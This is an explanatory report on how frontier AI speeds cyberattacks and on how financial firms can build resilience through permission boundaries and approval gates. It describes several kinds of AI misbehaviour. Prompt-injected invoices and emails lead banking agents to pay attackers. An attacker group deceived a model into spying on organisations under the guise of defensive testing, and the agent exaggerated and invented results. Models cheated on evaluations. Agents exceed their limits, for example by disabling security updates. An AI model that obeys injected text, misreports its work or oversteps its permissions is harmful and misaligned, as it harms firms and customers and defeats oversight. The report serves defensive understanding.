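# Frontier AI and the resilience of financial firms: permission boundaries, approval gates and containment testing

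## What are frontier AI, AI agents and operational resilience?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Since April 2026, financial regulators in several countries have warned that these models make it faster to find weaknesses in software and exploit them in attacks. The warnings concern banks, insurers and the companies that run payment and clearing systems. Some of these firms are also using AI agents, which are systems that can take actions as well as answer questions, in their own operations. Both developments matter for operational resilience, which is a firm's ability to keep delivering, or quickly restore, the services that customers and markets depend on.

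### Frontier models and agents

Frontier AI models are those at "the cutting edge of current capability", according to a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie, *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026). A model can therefore stop qualifying within a year as more capable ones appear.

Because these models are general-purpose, improving them for programmers is likely to make them more useful to attackers as well. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the AI company Anthropic traced the hacking ability of its model Claude Mythos Preview to the model's strength in coding and reasoning. Andrew Bailey (2026), Governor of the Bank of England, similarly wrote to Parliament's Treasury Committee that a model able to write code, use tools, recover from its errors and carry out long tasks is well equipped to find and exploit software flaws.

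Most of these models are large language models, which developers train on vast amounts of text. On its own, such a model takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses its own steps and acts through software tools. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies in five countries wrote together, lists external tools, external data, memory and planning workflows as the parts around the model. These parts and the controls on them make up the agent's harness. For example, a chatbot that receives a complaint about a card charge can draft a reply, while an agent built on the same model can look up the transaction, decide that the customer is right and refund the charge.

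### From a tool call to a change in the ledger

A tool call is a single request by an agent to another system, such as a database query or a payment instruction. Suppose a bank uses an agent to handle complaints about duplicate card charges. The agent may use two tools, one that looks up transactions and one that issues refunds. The bank's developers first write a description of each tool, giving its name, its purpose and the information it needs.

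A customer writes that a shop charged her £40 twice. The bank's application sends her message to the model along with the tool descriptions. The model returns a structured request naming the look-up tool, an account number and a range of dates. Nothing has happened in the bank's systems yet. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." The application reads the request, queries the database and sends the result back to the model. The result shows two identical charges, so the model requests the refund tool, giving the account and the amount. The application passes an instruction to the payment system, which credits the customer's account. The application then sends confirmation to the model, which writes a reply to the customer. The loop ends because the model has requested no further tool.

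Ordinary software, which the bank can write and control, sits between the model's request and the credit in the ledger. That software can refuse the refund, cap it, or hold it until an employee approves. A limit enforced there works whatever the model produces, so permission boundaries and approval gates belong outside the model.

The exceptions are a few tools, including web search and code execution, that Anthropic runs on its own servers. The customer's application usually sees the request and the result only after the tool has run. A bank therefore has to know whose computers run each tool.

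The loop also gives attackers a way in. On every round, the application sends the model the conversation so far, including whatever the tools have returned, so the bank's instructions and a stranger's email both reach the model as text through the same channel. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by planting text in material the agent reads, so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The attacker can do this without a password. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give the example of a phishing email whose hidden target is the agent monitoring the inbox, and whose text causes that agent to download malware. Web pages that an agent retrieves in a search can also carry such text.

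### The attack path

An attack path is the sequence of steps from reconnaissance, the scouting of a target, to the action that does harm. For example, a criminal group might try to steal money through a bank's payment system. In reconnaissance, the group learns which employees handle outgoing payments and what software the bank runs. It gains first access by getting into one employee's computer, which can open email and little else. It then gains privileges, the rights of a more powerful user such as an administrator. With those rights, it moves from the office network to the system that prepares payments. Finally, it takes the harmful action by releasing payments to accounts it controls.

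The bank loses no money until those payments go out, and each earlier step is a chance to notice the intruders and cut them off. Regulators fear that AI will shorten the time between these steps, leaving defenders less time to respond.

A single step on the path above may require several flaws. Vulnerability chaining means combining flaws, each of which may be minor, into one workable route. In one case that Anthropic described, Mythos Preview chained several vulnerabilities in the core of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of a machine. This is the step of gaining privileges.

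A firm can also shorten the path by its own choices. In a hypothetical scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and gains all the agent's permissions, including the ability to change contracts and approve payments. The attacker hardly needs to take the usual steps of gaining privileges and moving between systems, because the organisation has already given the agent high privileges and connected it to the systems that matter. The audit logs look normal because they record a trusted identity taking permitted actions. Security specialists call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which someone with little authority gets a more trusted party to act for them.

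### Attacker's instrument, defender's instrument, insider

AI can play three roles in a financial firm's security, and public discussion often conflates them. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), covers all three. It warns of models that find and chain vulnerabilities at machine speed, recommends using AI to detect and respond to attacks, and advises institutions to limit what AI may do autonomously in their own and their suppliers' systems.

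Attackers who use AI threaten a bank even if the bank uses no AI itself. The bank's exposure depends on its software, its suppliers and the speed of its remediation (removing vulnerabilities or making them unusable).

Defenders can use the same ability to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. In July 2026, Bailey judged that the most capable models had so far been used mainly for this purpose. Firms can also use AI to sort security alerts and detect unusual behaviour, and OSFI cautioned that institutions that don't use AI could fall behind attackers who do.

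The remaining role is that of an insider with delegated authority. A firm's own agent holds credentials and acts in the firm's name, much as an employee does, and it can do harm with no attacker involved. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, gives examples in its consultation *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). An agent might duplicate tasks, carry them out in the wrong order or go beyond its assigned range. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe an agent whose goal is to maximise a system's uptime and which disables security updates because they require a restart. An outsider who hijacks an agent can also use its legitimate access.

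Caution about this role is common. One institution in the Financial Stability Board's illustrations starts by using an agent for operational tasks and bars it from all financial transactions until it has been tested further. In those tests, reviewers try to persuade the agent to exceed its limits. The six cyber agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That advice is hard to reconcile with the commercial case for agents in banking, where much of the work involves money or personal data.

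A defensive tool can pose an insider threat. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a patching agent broad write access so that it can update company devices. A malicious employee asks the agent to apply a security patch everywhere and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to.

The two threats require different defences. Faster patching does little about an agent that misreads its task, and a permission boundary around a bank's own agent doesn't limit a model running on an attacker's computer. When the threats overlap, such as when an outsider takes over the bank's agent, the bank needs both kinds of defence.

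### How operational resilience rules work

Regulators had rules for disruption well before these models appeared, based on the premise that prevention will sometimes fail. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, defines resilience in *Operational resilience* (2026) as a bank's ability "to deliver critical operations through disruption" and tells banks to assume that disruptions will occur.

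British rules on operational resilience start with the important business service, which is a service that a firm provides to someone outside it and that could do serious damage if disrupted. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2021) sets out how the two main regulators define that damage differently. For the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, it means a risk to the firm's safety and soundness, to the protection of insurance policyholders or, for the most significant firms, to the stability of the financial system. For the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), it means intolerable harm to clients or a risk to the financial system or orderly markets. A bank's own payroll is not an important business service, but the rules do cover internal work that such a service depends on. For example, if a trade cannot go ahead without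 clearance from the risk department, the clearance process has to be resilient too.

The firm sets an impact tolerance, the maximum tolerable level of disruption, for each important business service. The tolerance must include a length of time, or a point in time such as the end of the day, and may add other measures, such as the volume of interrupted transactions. Some firms objected during consultation that a compulsory time limit could turn the work into a compliance exercise. The authorities kept the limit, arguing that firms would not plan properly for continuity without it.

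The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational resilience* gives the example of a firm that holds securities for asset managers. After six hours of disruption, its customers may be unable to settle trades, which concerns the FCA because it harms consumers. After eight hours, the damage to the firm's reputation threatens the firm itself, which concerns the PRA. The firm satisfies both regulators by investing to keep disruptions within six hours.

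The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) expects firms to disregard the cause and probability of a disruption when they set a tolerance. A six-hour outage counts the same whether a power failure or a criminal caused it. Firms then test whether they could stay within the tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios. The tests assume that the disruption has happened and concentrate on response and recovery. The PRA accepts that some firms could not cope with the loss of power or telecommunications, and that rapid technological change may leave a firm outside its tolerance for a time, because resilience takes time to build.

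Frontier AI therefore changes the scenarios that a firm must be able to survive, though it doesn't directly affect how long customers can do without a service. Bailey wrote that faster, more scalable and more complex attacks raise the bar for what counts as severe but plausible. A recovery plan that assumes a slow attack on one system may meet the tolerance on paper but fail against a quick attack on several.

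Recovery requires reliable data as well as speed. Under the PRA's policy, a service running on unreliable data is outside its tolerance, and suspending a service can do less harm than continuing it. If a bank restarts payments within the time limit after a break-in but cannot confirm that its account balances are correct, it has not yet recovered.

These rules took effect on 31 March 2022. According to the FCA's *Operational resilience*, firms had until 31 March 2025 to make sure they could operate within their tolerances. The rules had been in full force for about a year when the first model of the new kind appeared.

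### April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. The company reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before others had similar tools.

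Financial authorities reacted within weeks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street bank leaders to an urgent meeting, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore urges banks to fix security gaps amid Mythos AI fears*. Singapore's financial regulator urged banks to close their security gaps, and OSFI issued its bulletin the same month. In Britain, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a joint statement on 15 May. They tied their advice to existing resilience rules and said they did not intend to introduce new expectations.

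On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations and predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within six to twelve months. OpenAI already had one. Bailey told the Treasury Committee in July that its GPT-5.5, which Britain's AI Security Institute had evaluated in April, also showed a step change in cyber capability. By 6 October Anthropic was offering qualifying security professionals a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, through a vetting programme with three tiers of access. Restricting Mythos Preview gave Anthropic's partners a head start on repairs, but it could not stop other developers from building models with similar capabilities.

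## How could frontier AI shorten the path from reconnaissance to a damaging action?

Most stages of a cyberattack used to require skilled people, for example to choose a target or write a message that its employees would believe. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) treats this need for labour as a bottleneck for attackers. Frontier models could shorten the attack path by taking over much of this work and doing it faster. A bank can also unintentionally shorten the path by running an agent that already has the access an intruder would otherwise have to acquire.

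The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, adopted its formal *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) on 25 June 2026. According to the warning, frontier models can now build a ready-to-use exploit (a tool or technique for taking advantage of a flaw) in minutes or hours, while human experts used to need days or weeks. The ESRB called this "a collapse of defensive time buffers".

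British authorities said in a joint statement on 15 May that current models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", and doing so faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026). The US Federal Reserve has also warned of models that find unknown flaws, write exploits for them and chain those exploits together at machine speed. eWeek's *Fed Warns AI Can Chain Cyber Exploits* notes that the Fed credits this finding to outside researchers, not to its own tests.

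The ESRB didn't measure exploit-building times itself either. Its longer analysis, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), acknowledges that data on real-world use are limited but considers the available evidence broadly consistent. The mechanism behind the claim is easier to assess one stage of an attack at a time.

### Finding a flaw and building an exploit

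Once attackers know what software a bank runs, they need a flaw in it. The ESRB describes finding critical flaws in commercial software as infrequent, labour-intensive work for highly skilled specialists. A specialist reading a very large program has to guess where the mistakes are and leave much of the rest unread. A model can read far more of the code and follow up suspicions that a person wouldn't think worth the time. The ESRB notes reports of models finding flaws that had gone unnoticed in major systems for years.

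Attackers can learn about a software flaw from the patch that fixes it. Anyone who obtains the patch can compare the old and new versions of the software to see which code changed, and so roughly where the flaw was. According to the ESRB, even current models can consistently reverse engineer patches in very little time. Attackers can then use what they learn to target firms that haven't installed the patch.

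Attackers who know about a flaw still have work to do before they can use it. A public description often contains only a theoretical attack or a proof of concept, which demonstrates that the flaw is real. To make an exploit work reliably against a particular organisation, attackers have to adapt it to that organisation's software and settings, usually through repeated trial and error. The ESRB says the time needed for this work has shrunk from days or weeks to minutes or hours. It also reports that models can cut the time between the first use of an exploit and its widespread, automated use from weeks to hours.

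Attackers can do most of the work of building an exploit on their own computers, where the bank cannot see it. Faster exploit-building therefore affects patching first, because the bank has to install the patch before a working exploit reaches it. Banks have relied on exploits taking time to build, and use that time to test patches before installing them on critical systems. The ESRB warns of "unpatchable time windows", in which attackers can turn a patch into an exploit faster than a firm can test and install it.

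*Frontier and agentic AI*, a paper from Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, similarly frames speed as whether a firm can reduce an exposure before someone uses it. The paper is intended for research and discussion and does not represent DFSA policy.

### Linking the steps

Firms usually rank flaws by severity, likelihood of attack and potential damage, and leave the minor ones for later. Vulnerability chaining undermines this ranking because an attacker can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack.

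Finding such a route is a search problem. If an attacker knows of 30 minor flaws in a bank's systems, there are 870 ways to use two of them in sequence and 24,360 ways to use three. Nearly all of these combinations are useless to the attacker. A human expert uses experience to pick a few that look promising, while a model can try many more. The ESRB expects attackers to use models to chain flaws together and to discover complex attack paths that people have overlooked.

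Attacks also go wrong, for example when a password no longer works or a program is a different version from the one the attacker expected. A person then has to work out what the error message means and try something else.

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, argue in *A Mythos moment?* that AI models are well suited to cyberattacks (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026). An attack is a structured sequence, and each step produces logs, error messages or code that a model can read as immediate feedback for the next. In their view, the turning point comes when a model can reliably link steps and adapt them to a target with little human oversight, which is harder than finding a single exploit.

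Being able to recover from errors can greatly improve an attacker's chance of completing a long attack. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an attack has 20 steps, each with a 90% chance of success. An attacker who must give up at the first failure completes about 12% of attempts. If the attacker can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, the figure rises to about 82%. This calculation leaves out detection, however. Failed attempts inside a bank's network can set off alerts, so an attacker who retries may also be easier to notice.

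Some delays don't depend on the attacker's skill. An employee has to open the message, or an administrator has to log in before the attacker can steal the password. A payment may have to wait until the payment system opens. Attackers also sometimes move slowly on purpose to avoid attention, and a faster model gives them no reason to speed up.

The ESRB's warning refers to "fully automated cyber-attacks", but its longer analysis explains that the entire attack chain is not fully autonomous. Attackers can instead place AI agents in a pipeline that runs without human intervention once someone has built it and pointed it at a target.

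Attackers also don't need new flaws to benefit from speed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that none of the weaknesses exploited in a recent wave of AI-assisted attacks was new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). In one case that the security company Sygnia documented, an intruder's AI agent cut the time needed for a cloud breach from several weeks to about 72 hours without using any unknown flaw, according to SecurityBrief UK. These reports suggest that a bank could patch every newly discovered flaw on time and still face faster attacks through stolen passwords or badly configured systems.

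### Attacking many targets at once

A team of human experts can attack only a few banks at a time, so it tends to choose those with the largest expected return. Attackers who use AI models can run many copies in parallel. This gives them more attempts and makes smaller firms worth the effort, though it doesn't make any one attack faster.

Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that an attempt at a full attack uses about 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. At mid-2026 cloud prices, that would cost roughly $5,000 to $10,000 with Claude Mythos Preview and about a fifth as much with several other frontier models. With the cheapest models they considered, it could cost as little as $50 to $100.

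The lowest figures are the cost per attempt, not per success. If a $100 attempt works once in a hundred tries, each success costs $10,000 on average. A cheap model that cannot finish the attack saves the attacker nothing. Even so, the estimates are low compared with the wages of a skilled team, and the ESRB expects the lower cost to increase the number of people who can seriously threaten a financial institution.

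Defenders can use the same models, and Aldasoro and colleagues note that the feedback that helps an attacker also helps a defender anticipate and detect intrusions. But because a bank must protect every system continuously and an attacker needs only one route in, the attacker may still gain more if both sides adopt the models at the same pace.

### Hijacking an agent that already has access

The path is even shorter when the bank has already given an AI agent the access the attacker wants. The DFSA describes the risk as a combination of greater capability, connected access and the authority to act.

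Suppose a bank lets an agent read emails from suppliers, match their invoices to contracts and pay the invoices. To attack through the agent, a criminal group needs to learn that the agent exists and what it reads. The group then sends an invoice containing a prompt injection. If the agent follows the injected instructions, it uses its own valid credentials to pay the group from the bank's account.

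The email replaces the break-in, and the group can skip the middle of the attack path because the agent already has access, as in the cyber agencies' procurement scenario. The group also needs no exploit in the usual sense, so installing every available patch would not stop the attack.

The path is shorter here mainly because the bank decided to delegate authority, whether or not the ESRB's claim about exploit-building is right. A person with an email account could write the invoice without AI, though a frontier model might help by producing and testing many versions of the text.

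An attacker trying to hijack an agent usually cannot see its instructions or tools and has to guess what wording will work. Even a successful attacker gains only the access the agent has. If the agent can look up invoices but cannot pay them, the attacker may obtain confidential data but would need another route to move money.

Speed adds to the problem when an agent has broad powers. The NCSC and its partner agencies caution that problems can be harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review their actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. An agent could pay a fraudulent invoice within seconds of reading the email, whereas an employee might hesitate or ask a colleague first.

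### The timing condition

Whether a shorter path leads to harm depends on how quickly the bank responds. For an attack that would work if nobody interfered, the condition for success is:

**attack time < detection time + decision time + containment time**

Attack time runs from the first step the bank could observe to the damaging action. Detection time runs from that same step until a person or a system recognises the attack. Decision time is how long it then takes someone with authority to order a response. Containment time is how long the response takes to cut the attacker off.

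Attack time starts at the first step the bank could observe, because the bank cannot respond to anything earlier. It excludes work on the attacker's own computers, so the ESRB's figure of minutes or hours for building an exploit is not an attack time. An attacker might build an exploit in an hour and then spend two weeks inside the bank. Faster exploit-building shortens attack time only when the attacker has to do some of that work during the intrusion, for example after finding an unfamiliar internal system.

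In a hypothetical example, a bank needs 24 hours to detect an intrusion, 8 hours to decide what to do and 16 hours to contain it, for a total of 48 hours. The bank would stop a 20-day attack with 18 days to spare. The same response would be too slow for an 8-hour attack, because the attacker would have taken the money 16 hours before the bank detected the intrusion.

| Illustrative case | Attack time | Detection | Decision | Containment | Total response | Outcome |
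|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow attack | 480 hours | 24 | 8 | 16 | 48 hours | Stopped |
| Fast attack | 8 hours | 24 | 8 | 16 | 48 hours | Succeeds |
| Fast attack, earlier detection | 8 hours | 2 | 8 | 16 | 26 hours | Succeeds |
| Fast attack, faster decision and containment | 8 hours | 24 | 1 | 1 | 26 hours | Succeeds |
| Fast attack, whole response faster | 8 hours | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 hours | Stopped |
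| Longer path, earlier detection | 30 hours | 2 | 8 | 16 | 26 hours | Stopped |

An expensive improvement to one part of the response can leave the outcome unchanged. In this example, the bank could cut its detection time from a day to two hours and still lose the money, because deciding and containing take another 24 hours. That 26-hour response would be fast enough if the bank also lengthened the attacker's path to 30 hours.

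A hijacked agent can both shorten an attack and delay its detection. The attack may take only minutes, since the first observable step is the arrival of an email and the damaging action follows almost at once. Detection may take longer because the email looks like ordinary business and the payment comes from an authorised account.

### What each defence changes

In their joint statement, the British authorities ask firms for protective, detective, containment and response capabilities, as the FCA sets out. These capabilities act on different parts of the condition.

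Protective measures can block an attack or lengthen its path. A bank that separates its office network from its payment system forces an intruder to find a way across. Narrowing an agent's permissions restores some of the stages that delegation removed. In December the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

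Models weaken some of these obstacles more than others. An obstacle that works mainly because it is tedious, such as a confusing network that takes a person days to map, may barely slow a model. A requirement that a second employee approve a payment from a separate device remains more effective, because the attacker cannot get past it just by working faster.

A bank can detect an attack sooner by recognising the same signs faster or by making an earlier step visible. For example, it might create a decoy account that no employee has any reason to use, so that any login attempt suggests an intruder. Detecting the attack at an earlier step gives the bank more time before the damaging action.

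How quickly a firm can stop an attack often depends on people as much as on technology. If only a senior manager can order the payment system offline, the response to an attack at three in the morning has to wait until that manager wakes up and understands the situation. The policy paper *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* calls this delay "decision latency" and describes a shift from having a person authorise each action at the time to making those choices when the system is designed. For instance, a bank could decide beforehand that software may suspend an account as soon as certain signs appear together.

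Automatic responses carry their own risk. The ESRB describes a choice between giving attackers more time inside a firm's systems and responding immediately in a way that could interrupt its services. Halting payments over a false alarm harms customers without stopping an attack. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* says that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers, and this risk may be part of the reason. An attacker can usually try again after a model makes a mistake, but a bank's mistake can itself cause serious disruption.

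The timing condition is simplest for harm that happens all at once, such as a single large payment. Thieves who copy customer records do more damage the longer they have access, so late containment still reduces the loss. Some payments can be recalled if the bank acts quickly.

Other actions cannot be undone, and even a fast response may then be useless. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) proves mathematically that only prevention can work against irreversible harm, not detection and reversal. The paper is preliminary and gives the two Federal Reserve economists' own views. Its proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, which isn't true of an approval gate that holds a payment before it leaves the bank.

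The result matters most for agents that can directly move money or change records. If the first observable sign of a hijacking is an irreversible payment, the attack time is zero and no response can be fast enough. The bank has to either deny the agent the power to make that payment or require approval before the payment goes through.

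## How strong is the evidence that AI speeds up attacks?

The public evidence is mainly controlled tests, counts of newly found flaws and a few documented attacks. In the tests, AI models have carried out long attacks on simulated networks without human help, though nobody was defending those networks. The documented attacks had real victims, but people did part of the work.

### Tests on simulated networks

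Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. Some of its tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". These tasks test one skill at a time. Other tests use a cyber range, a simulated network where the model must link many steps into a complete attack.

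AISI's most-used range is The Last Ones, which imitates a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Models can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could solve before April 2025.

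OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level within weeks. AISI first reported that the model had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI's May update, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reported 3 of 10. By then AISI had also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also completed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The original version had never completed it.

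With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so these results are not enough to show whether Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 is better at the attack. They are better evidence that both models improved on earlier ones, none of which had completed it.

Some sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos Preview could do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts their argument that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is a fair objection to treating Mythos Preview as unique, but it should not reassure banks much, because it suggests that more than one model has these capabilities.

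A well-funded attacker could get further than AISI did with the same model by using more computing power. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that each tenfold increase in the computing power used brought roughly the same gain in performance, with no sign of a plateau.

AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, it was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI calculated that the horizon of the leading models was doubling every 8 months, a rate that would almost triple it in a year. By February 2026 AISI had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would mean an almost sixfold increase in a year.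 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

The time horizons of the newest models are hard to measure because the test has too few difficult tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Many of the human completion times are experts' estimates, because AISI timed people on only a little over a third of the tasks.

These tests show how much skilled work a model can take over, but they don't measure speed directly. The 20 hours for The Last Ones and the time horizons describe how long a person would need, and AISI reports the model's own effort in tokens. Handing this work to a model probably makes attacks faster, but a different test would be needed to measure how many hours a criminal group saves.

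Models sometimes reach a test's goal in ways the testers didn't intend. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A shortcut that exists only in a simulation wouldn't work against a bank, so researchers have to check how a model succeeded.

### How a test range differs from a bank

A model on The Last Ones could try hundreds of passwords in a minute and carry on unnoticed. At a bank, that many failed logins would probably set off an alert, and an analyst could lock the account and disconnect the computer.

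AISI's original ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and models are not penalised for actions that would trigger an alarm. Detection time in the timing condition is therefore infinite. Completing a range shows that a model can follow the attack path, but not that it could finish before a bank stopped it.

The model also has the advantage of starting with access to the network. The designers have built in a route to the goal, whereas an attacker at a bank doesn't know whether one exists. The simulated network in The Last Ones is also small, with about 20 computers, according to the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), which ran a joint evaluation with AISI in July.

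AISI judged from its April results that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems by itself once it had access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

Other features of the tests probably make models look weaker than they are. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the token limit, and AISI used a simple harness for its time-horizon tests. A real attacker could also help a model that got stuck.

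One exercise used a live cloud environment instead of a range. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of the institute's own research platform. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This is good evidence that models can find real weaknesses in a defended system. But the staff directing the models were the platform's own engineers and security staff, who knew it far better than an outsider would.

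### The tougher ranges of December 2026

On 8 December 2026 AISI published results from three new ranges with stronger security. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed about equally well on them, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it, run it on their own computers and modify it.

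The first new range, Doing Life, follows basic security guidance. Every computer runs antivirus software, and the designers have disabled the weaker login methods. The model starts inside the network and has to complete 23 steps. In Doing Life Advanced, the model starts outside the network with no password and can get in only through a vulnerable website. The computers behind the site have up-to-date patches, and user accounts have fewer privileges.

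Zero Energy is the hardest of the three. Its designers planted no attack path, and a security review found no known way to break in. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 each made 12 attempts without completing a full attack. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models, however, succeeded in every run they completed (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*). They must have found a route the reviewers missed.

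| Range | Security | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Undefended, planted route | Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Undefended, planted route | Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Undefended, planted route | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Doing Life | Antivirus and basic hardening, planted route | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 10 |
| Doing Life | Antivirus and basic hardening, planted route | Mythos 5 | 2 of 10 |
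| Doing Life Advanced | Patched computers, start from outside, planted route | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Patched computers, start from outside, planted route | Mythos 5 | None |
| Zero Energy | No known route | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 0 of 12 |
| Zero Energy | No known route | Mythos 5 | 0 of 12 |
| Zero Energy | No known route | GPT-6 Astra models | Every completed run |

These networks resemble a bank's more closely than The Last Ones does, but they still had no defenders or incident response, and setting off an alert carried no penalty. They also had no cloud services, which many banks use. The results show that basic hardening alone doesn't reliably stop the best models. It is still unknown how much protection a competent security team would add.

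### What the vulnerability count measures

According to a note in Bailey's letter, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software by 22 May 2026. Anyone can read and reuse the code of such software, and banks often depend on it through their suppliers, so a flaw in one widely used component can expose many firms at once.

A candidate is a suspected flaw. Before the software's maintainers can repair it, someone has to reproduce it, rule out a false alarm or a duplicate, and judge whether an attacker could reach the faulty code in practice. The count is good evidence that a model can produce candidates in very large numbers, but it doesn't measure how many are real, how many are serious or how many the maintainers have fixed.

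An attacker still has to turn a confirmed flaw into a working exploit. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures whether a model can do this with 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run commands of their choice on the target. CAISI reported in July that the most capable models achieved this on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, achieved it on none.

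The best models could fully exploit about half of a set of flaws that people had already found and confirmed. That is remarkable for automated tools, and it supports the ESRB's claim that building exploits has become much easier. But it can't support an estimate of how many of Anthropic's 23,019 candidates an attacker could use, because the software and the selection of flaws are different.

Public disclosures of serious flaws rose sharply later in the year. In October 2026 so many critical flaws were disclosed at once, including some in the software-development platform GitLab, that people began calling it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described this as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models started to materialise. His best guess was that more people and resources were going into patching behind the scenes. A disclosure often means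 that defenders found the flaw and are fixing it, so a surge can reflect better defence as well as greater danger, but either way it creates more urgent work for banks.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations, including some in finance. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls it the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous cyberattack conducted at scale outside a laboratory.

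The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It scouted the targets, found and exploited vulnerabilities, collected passwords and moved through the victims' networks. It then sorted the stolen data and wrote up what it had done. It worked on many targets at once.

People made this possible by building the software that directed the agent and deceiving the model into believing it was carrying out defensive security tests. They stepped in at a few decision points during the campaign, and they had to check the agent's findings because it exaggerated some results and invented others.

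The human share of the work limits how much time AI could have saved. If the AI had done its 80 to 90% instantly and people had taken as long as before over the rest, the whole campaign would have been roughly five to ten times faster. The actual gain would be smaller, because the agent needed some time and its false results created extra work. This is still a large saving, but the campaign was far slower than an attack that runs entirely at machine speed.

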